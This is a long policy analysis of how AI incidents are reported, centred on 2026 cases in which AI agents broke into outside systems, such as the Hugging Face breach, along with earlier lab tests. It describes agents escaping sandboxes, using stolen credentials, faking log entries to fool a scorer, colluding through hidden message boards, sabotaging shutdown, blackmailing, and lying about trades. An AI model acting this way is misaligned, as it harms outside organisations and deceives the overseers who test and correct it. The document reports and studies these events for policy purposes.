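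After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent also announced an understanding that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It also has little to do with reporting, since a government could keep humans involved in such decisions and still not know what a private developer's agents were doing.

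The most serious criticism of the channel is that the governments may have nothing to send through it. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that frontier developers in the US and China do not currently supply the information the channel would need. The Chinese government has broad power over its technology companies, but it divides AI supervision among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

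Suppose an American developer's agent enters the network of a Chinese power company. The company traces the intrusion to a server in the US, and Chinese officials ask Washington whether it is an attack. The developer hasn't read its logs yet, and even when it does, it may not have to report the intrusion to anyone in the US. American officials can truthfully say only that their government didn't order it. In the same Straits Times article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes this danger of mistaken intent. His comments followed OpenAI's acknowledgment that its agents had entered websites including an Australian government data portal.

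The call could still help, because Washington could ask the few American companies capable of building such an agent to search their logs, and one of them might find the answer within hours. Beijing might wait before retaliating if it had somebody to talk to. But the companies would be answering voluntarily, and the Chinese power company would have to notice the agent first. Each government also has a reason to keep quiet, because a candid warning would reveal to a rival what its models can do. Bessent has described US technological leadership as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Silence would be harder to justify if the two governments agreed on a list of events that each must report.

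## 2023 to June 2026: the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. By then, researchers had spent almost three years publishing tests in which models deceived people or left their assigned task. In the first half of 2026, agents from at least three developers also entered other organisations' computers without permission. Governments could read the tests as soon as they were published, but they learned of the intrusions months after they happened, often because the developers hadn't noticed them either.

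### Laboratory tests

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, presented one of the earliest warnings to governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) describe the experiment in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. GPT-4 played a stock trader at a fictional company that badly needed a profit. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 made the trade in roughly three-quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it then gave its manager a false reason for the trade, although nobody had told it to lie.

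The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a model leaving its task. The model, o1, was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which it had to find a secret text on a practice computer. The practice computer had failed to start, so o1 could not solve the exercise as its designers intended. It explored the test network, found a configuration mistake in the system that ran the exercise, and got the text from there. OpenAI described a single event, and o1 did not break into an outside organisation. But some of the 2026 break-ins began in the same way, with a hacking test, a target that the model couldn't reach and a mistake in the set-up.

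In 2025 Palisade Research, a US group, tested whether models would let people turn them off (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*). The researchers gave models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in seven of 100.

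Google DeepMind's Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) offered a less alarming explanation for the sabotage in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The model had been asked both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When they told it plainly that the shutdown took priority, the model stopped sabotaging it. This is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation, but it is less reassuring about agents in general, because people often give ambiguous instructions.

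In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming models to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, whose researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They call for clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and less talk of what a model "wants". Many of the scheming tests also used contrived stories that left the model few good options, so a high rate of bad behaviour in a test didn't imply a high rate in ordinary use.

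However, an artificial setting can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 was its first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment risks. A month later, the company published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which includes a test in which a model could blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model happened to write.

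GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude Opus 4 are old models, so these rates are poor guides to the agents of 2026. Later evidence from ordinary training is more useful. In September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reported that OpenAI had published six cases of unexpected behaviour, including models that hid mistakes from users. Nobody had staged these cases to provoke deception, though OpenAI warned that they did not show how often it happens.

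In 2025 a sceptical lawmaker could still reply that none of these models had entered a stranger's computer. The earliest disclosed case of an agent doing so on its own happened in January 2026, and its developer did not find out until August.

### An espionage campaign that people directed

In September 2025 Anthropic detected state-linked hackers using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also produced false reports of success, which made extra work for the hackers.

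This was misuse, because people chose the targets and Claude did roughly what they wanted. It was still a warning about autonomous incidents, because it showed that an agent could carry out most of an intrusion with little supervision.

Anthropic handled this case much faster than the later ones. It investigated for about ten days, banning accounts, notifying victims and working with authorities, and told the public on 13 November. It caught the campaign because it monitored its customers' accounts for misuse, but for a time it ran the models in its own hacking tests without the monitoring it normally applies to released models.

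### Break-ins during hacking tests

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its own records for similar incidents two days later. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems.

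All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises with Irregular, an Israeli company that tests the security of AI systems. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

In the first case, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 entered the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the systems as real in its reasoning but kept going.

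In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude then entered more of that company's systems. Early in its reasoning trace, Claude had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026.

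In the third case, an unreleased research model looked at roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It stopped when it inferred that its target was a real company.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude was pursuing the goal it was given and had false information about where it was. That is fair for most of the runs, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising real systems. Lawyers could argue about whether Claude exceeded its authority, because the instructions put no limits on where it could look. A reporting trigger based on unauthorised access would avoid that argument, because none of the three organisations had given permission.

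Anthropic notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations on 27 July. Neither organisation had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account three days later. The account does not mention notifying a public authority.

The review had also missed a case, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the records overlooked a set of runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered another organisation's systems in January, the month California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases.

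Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular investigated after the Hugging Face breach and told Google at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but confirmed the break-ins publicly only on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* was about to report them. According to Google, the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

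Google had decided it didn't need to tell the public because Gemini had done no damage. This reasoning resembles the harm-based triggers in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Google's reasoning ignored how useful the information would be to other developers, who were running similar tests, in some cases with the same contractor. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company had notified authorities, but does not name the authorities or give a date.

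Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked a company during a test by Irregular, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Irregular's tests had therefore let models from three developers onto the open internet. Like US airlines before 1976, AI developers had no shared channel for warning one another. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found three break-ins within three days, and Google learned of another three within about ten days. If somebody had noticed the January case at the time and told the other developers, they could have checked their tests before most of these break-ins happened.

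### OpenAI's agents in May

OpenAI's agents left traces in several public places that spring. The operators of RubyGems, a public library of code written in the Ruby programming language, took the agents' activity there for an attack. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, who work with an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective, traced the activity in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026). The agents uploaded their first package on 5 May and more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages. The agents uploaded five more packages later in May and another 83 on 18 June.

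Security companies noticed the flood of packages immediately but couldn't explain it. The packages mostly collected public information from UK local government websites. Some also tried to steal users' access keys, and Kitts and colleagues don't know whether any succeeded.

The link to OpenAI rested at first on circumstantial evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a text detector classified a sample of them as AI-written. But names are easy to fake, and such detectors can't identify which company's model wrote a text. Stronger evidence was that the agents accessed 49 of the same files as a group that had taken over a German wiki. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that OpenAI then confirmed its agents' involvement, which removed most of the doubt. The company described their tasks as benign and the information as public.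 The tasks may well have been benign, but this doesn't answer the charge that the agents tried to steal keys while carrying them out.

OpenAI apparently didn't know about any of this until September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that employees realised their agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found it. The victim had known about the attack for four months but couldn't identify the attacker, and OpenAI had not made the connection despite having access to the agents' records.

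On 13 May, two months before the July breach, the same agents or similar ones also took over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers. Outside experts thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, though they had no evidence that it led to a break-in. In August, OpenAI disclosed the theft of one user's credential. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered the wider probing, and OpenAI then privately notified Hugging Face.

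Wiedermann-Möller believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had caught the probing in May. OpenAI has said that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a quicker response. His claim is plausible but unproven, because nobody has shown that the agents in July relied on anything from the earlier attempt. Still, most security teams would have reason to suspend an experiment if its agents hijacked accounts and tested a company's defences.

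OpenAI's agents turned a dormant German wiki into a message board for themselves. Company officials decided against disclosing this because they did not consider it a security incident and had reported similar behaviour before, CNA reports. The public found out in early September. A developer that discloses only what it considers a security incident can leave out cases like this one.

OpenAI held back other discoveries until 16 September, when it published six cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, a model looking up earnings figures for a Californian county used an access key without authorisation, failed to get the figures and made some up. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, but took almost four months to publish it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes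 two milder cases, from October 2025 and April 2026, in which models uploaded files to the public internet without being asked.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching what Australia spends on medicines. It requested information from a public website of statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The website refused some of the requests, and the agent found a way into the system behind it. It read some internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the government later described most of the information accessed as not particularly sensitive.

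Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and messages, an unusually full record, to reconstruct the delays that followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

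Nobody at the agency noticed the email for about 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence service) and took the website offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. By then, officials worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company not to comment publicly unless both sides agreed.

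Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. The Associated Press article *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its method of notification was unacceptable. OpenAI took up to 55 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to send the email, and the government investigated during the last 14.

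The government's two-week delay is easier to defend than OpenAI's month-long one. Officials had to confirm the weakness and fix it before disclosing it publicly. OpenAI could have warned them while it was still investigating, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company later apologised for waiting until it had finished. OpenAI's caution had some basis, because early findings can be wrong, as Australia's first account was. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the agent's visits to three other Australian websites appeared normal. The later timeline shows that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

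### How long the warnings took

The table covers incidents in which agents acted on their own in real systems, and leaves out the espionage campaign. Each delay runs from the event to the first dated notice to an authority or the public. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delays. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Authority told | Public learned | Who found it | Delay in days |
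|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters one organisation | January | August | Unknown | 9 September | Anthropic | 221 to 251 |
| Claude enters three organisations | From April | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Unknown | Unknown | Early September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agents flood RubyGems | From 5 May | After outsiders found it | Unknown | Flood: 12 May; OpenAI's role: 11 September | Outside researchers | 129 for OpenAI's role |
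| Agents probe Hugging Face through users' accounts | 13 May | Partly by August | Unknown | Partly in August, the rest in September | OpenAI in part; an outside researcher | 80 to 110 for the first part; at least 111 for the rest |
| Gemini enters three companies | May | End of July | Unknown | 18 September | Irregular | 110 to 140 |
| OpenAI model uses a key without authorisation | Unknown | 25 May | Unknown | 16 September | OpenAI | At least 114 |
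| Agents try to enter Library and Archives Canada (link to OpenAI unconfirmed) | 28 May and 9 June | Unknown | 28 September | 28 September | Transluce, a research group | 123 from the first attempt |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI | 84 |

The Medicare figure drops to 83 days if both dates are in Australian time, because the breach happened there early on 19 June.

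OpenAI's email to Services Australia is the earliest dated notice to a public authority in the table, and Services Australia received it as the victim rather than as a regulator. Anthropic or OpenAI may have sent California a confidential report. But they could not have reported incidents they hadn't noticed, and the developers missed most of these when they happened. So several warnings reached no regulator at the time, and in the RubyGems case the developer learned from outsiders what its own agents had done.

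The companies' silence may also have been legal. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold in the state laws, and only California's of the three was in force. The low known harm is the best argument for the narrow thresholds. Nobody was injured, Gemini reportedly stopped each time, and Australian officials rated the Medicare breach low-impact. A regulator that received all nine reports in June might have filed them as minor, but it might also have noticed that several developers' agents were escaping hacking tests in the same way. None of the companies could see that pattern from its own records.

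A shorter reporting deadline would have done little to reduce the longest delays. If SB 53 had required developers to report any unauthorised access within 15 days of discovery, Anthropic could still legally have waited until August to report the January break-in. The 15 days for RubyGems would have begun only after the Nightingale Collective, rather than OpenAI, had investigated the incident. The deadline would have made more difference to the Medicare breach, where OpenAI had the facts on file for at least 29 days, and to the Gemini cases, which Google knew about for roughly seven weeks before the public did. In the other cases, developers would first have had to find the incidents by reading their own test logs.

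## July 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the laws it was measured against

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed first and announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI then connected the agents to its own tests, which gave officials and lawyers a well-documented case for testing the reporting rules. Hardly any of the rules clearly required OpenAI to report the incident to a government.

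### What happened, by date

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what its models could do without them, and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, did the rest.

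OpenAI had some warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages in the service that supplied their software packages. They advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought that service down, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

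From 8 July, agents in the new runs used another weakness in the same service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset and passed them to the others. On 11 July agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

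They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They copied four private code repositories and collected internal credentials, including some for the company's private network and messaging platform. They also read private data, downloaded a 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and copied parts of other private datasets into public ones. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a further change, which never reached the live product.

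Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later it announced an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and said it had gone to the police. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail, because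 it was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI stopped the tests and announced its part on 21 July.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would therefore have started on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face ended the attack and four days after it told the public. A government would have heard in time only if the rule had covered OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, although they had harmed nobody outside the company.

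### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate, and they spent six days at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

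The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the ExploitGym scorer worked, although OpenAI had described the motive in July as stealing exam answers. Perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and the agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They didn't submit the answers because they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had taken a shortcut. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted them and received full marks at once.

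OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. It let them interview nine researchers and invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had marked.

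OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' activity in May and their later attack on OpenAI itself. Nearly all of the seven agreed questions were about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, collaboration and concealment. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or how well the company had investigated. They also could not question the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the breach.

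Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), too much for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They did find that it was too charitable to an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear.

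The investigation provides good evidence about the agents' behavior but almost none about OpenAI's. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for investigators to have the kind of access the US air accident board has, required by law if companies won't grant it. That board decides which questions to investigate, whereas Wijk and colleagues were there by invitation. They acknowledge that when they negotiated the wording, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

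### Failed containment or a misaligned model

People who have studied the breach disagree about whether the sandbox or the models failed. A misaligned model pursues goals or uses methods that its developer did not want.

The set-up supports the containment view. OpenAI told the models to hack, removed their filters, gave many of them impossible tasks and connected them all to one flawed service. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI believes the monitoring it uses on released products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

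However, the agents knew the rules. Their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in each target and warned that any other route would count as a failure. They discussed that limit at length and then put enormous effort into getting round it. Agents joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their task, and some worked on ways to falsify the records of what they had done. At least one agent called what the others were doing malicious and refused to take part. So the agents did have a choice, although one refusal is little evidence of how many would have refused.

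OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That seems right, because a hole in a sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they used other people's passwords once outside. Training may explain some of this without malice. OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when agents could use an unauthorised message board and internet access, so the model may well have learned that such methods work. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, although the remedy depends on it. A better sandbox protects outsiders during tests, but a model that has learned to treat rules as obstacles could do the same elsewhere.

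The dispute also affects how some of the laws apply. The EU's reporting duty depends on an incident's consequences, so a regulator can apply it without knowing why the agents acted. But California's law depends partly on whether the model deceived its developer, and computer misuse law depends on what a person intended.

### California: not reportable, according to the state

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

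This is plainly correct for three of the law's four kinds of incident, because nobody died or was injured and no catastrophic risk materialised. The fourth falls under the clause on deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, because each of the clause's three elements was in some doubt.

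For the incident to qualify, the model must have used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Wijk and colleagues have since found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the recorded command was not the one the computer had run. All the examples they found were small trials. But the agents were developing the technique to fool a scorer they believed was part of OpenAI's test, which comes close to deceiving the developer.

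The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion applies only to tests meant to draw out deception. ExploitGym tests hacking, and Arnold and Llerena think this element was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

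Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, since an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The Attorney General could answer that hundreds of agents had taken over much of a company's infrastructure within a day and without human direction, and that the next company attacked might run a hospital. But the deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk, and a few faked test entries demonstrate much less than the attack as a whole.

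Snow's answer is therefore still the more likely one, but it is less certain than it was on 10 August, because METR published its evidence of faked records 16 days later. Arnold and Llerena object more to the clause's design than to the result. A company often can't judge whether there was deception or increased risk until it has investigated, whereas a government wants a report so that it can find out. Even if the breach had been reportable, California might have learned little, since the law requires only a short statement. OpenAI's voluntary account was 37 pages long and METR's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

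The New York and Illinois laws would raise the same doubts, but neither was in force.

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because the bill listed autonomous behaviour and failed controls as reportable without requiring deception, although the state would still have had to show that the event "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm. The clause on failed controls might also have applied to what OpenAI found on 5 July. If so, the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day agents in the new runs reached the internet. A report that day would have prevented nothing unless someone in the Attorney General's office had read it immediately and telephoned OpenAI, but the state would have known of the problem before Hugging Face did.

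### The European Union: OpenAI reported, perhaps without having to

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For the Hugging Face breach, that means no later than 21 July, about a day after OpenAI had made the connection. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes the information as voluntary. The formal incident report that the Commission confirmed in September concerned the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis questioned whether OpenAI had owed that report, and much of his reasoning also applies to the Hugging Face breach.

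Article 55 of the AI Act covers only "serious incidents", and the breach may not have caused the kind of harm that qualifies. Nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure failed and no physical property was damaged. The breach could still qualify if it led to an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The agents read private data belonging to Hugging Face's users, and if this included personal data, a lawyer could reasonably argue that such an infringement occurred.

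It is also unclear whether Article 55 covers the model, because the article applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI says an internal model did most of the hacking. On 21 July OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model", but by 26 August OpenAI was describing it as a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI may have been correcting a hasty first statement, but the difference matters legally because the Commission treats a pre-release version as part of any released model from the same large training run. Outsiders can't easily check whether the prototype shares a training run with a released model, because OpenAI had METR remove details of how it was trained.

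GPT-5.6 Sol gives the Commission a much firmer basis. One agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face production worker. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models. These were small parts of the breach, but they would have been an intrusion even without the internal model. The Act's research exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, and GPT-5.6 was already on the market. OpenAI could reply that the tested version was not the commercial product, since it ran without the usual filters. That reply is fairly weak, because the filters are separate safeguards and Article 55 applies to the model.

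A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* has put forward a broader theory. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree, and the Act's text supports them. It makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions but doesn't mention escapes. The Commission doesn't need this theory for the Hugging Face breach, because a released model was involved, but it would need it if the next breach involved only an internal model.

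The Commission may also be able to act without deciding whether the incidents had to be reported. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that unnamed sources told Bloomberg the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 makes risk assessment a separate duty, which a company can breach whether or not it had to report an incident.

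The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer than the Act on this point. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have ended on 25 July, and OpenAI's private notice would have met it if the notice contained what the Code requires. Hennis notes that, under the Code, developers should also reassess their safety framework when near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. By that standard, agents with administrator control of an internal service seemed a good reason for OpenAI to reassess before it resumed testing on 7 July. But the reassessment would have been internal, and the AI Office would not have received a report of the near miss.

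### Data breach rules and the company that was attacked

Data protection law applies even when the attacker isn't human. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) define a personal data breach by the security failure and its consequences. The definition includes accidents and has never required a human culprit. The organisation that controls the data must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, if feasible, and can send further details later.

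This duty applied to Hugging Face, a US company, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. If Hugging Face realised on 13 July that the intruder had reached personal data, its 72 hours ended on 16 July, the day of its public statement. At that point it was still working out whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data. An organisation doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, and stolen source code or machine passwords don't count as personal data by themselves.

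OpenAI's position is much less clear. Its agents had copied users' private data and republished some of it. But the GDPR defines a controller as whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and nobody at OpenAI had decided to collect anything from Hugging Face's users. A regulator might argue that OpenAI is responsible for what the agents gathered because it chose to run them. No court seems to have settled the question.

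The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity also requires the victim to report. Organisations within its scope must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, whether or not personal data was involved. Like CIRCIA, both sets of rules depend on the victim noticing the incident. Hugging Face did so within days, but two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered did not.

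Since December 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In July neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was listed, so the rule didn't apply. If OpenAI had been listed, the rule could have covered it even though Hugging Face was the victim, because the rule includes unauthorised events on a company's own systems, and the agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's lawyers would then have had to decide whether the incident was material. The company reported no effect on customers' data or on its products, which would have made it easier to decide that it wasn't.

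### Computer misuse: whose intent?

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same to Hugging Face, people would call it cyber-espionage, and it would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. That law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but an agent is not legally a person, and OpenAI's staff did not know their agents were inside Hugging Face.

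The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises the same problem. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, including "causing an act to be done", which could describe launching an agent. Recklessness about the damage is enough under section 3, even without intent, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. The analysis on Mondaq concludes that the section would not seem to apply to someone who was unaware that the agent would act against another party's computer.

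A prosecutor might point out that by 5 July OpenAI's staff had seen agents take over one of the company's own services, and that the tests were running again two days later. This shows that staff knew their agents would go beyond a task, but not that they knew the agents would attack somebody else. It would be stronger evidence in a civil claim, where Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, was careless and caused its losses. Courts may also have to decide whether a company is liable for an agent that goes beyond its task in the same way as for an employee who breaks the law at work, regardless of what managers knew.

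None of this creates a duty to report. Hugging Face went to the police by choice, and OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to a spokesperson. Criminal law may even discourage candour, because an early, detailed report could give a prosecutor the missing evidence of knowledge.

| Rule | Did it require a report of the breach? | What decided the answer |
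|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES; probably correct | Nobody was hurt, and the faked records may not demonstrate a higher catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | No | Neither law was in force |
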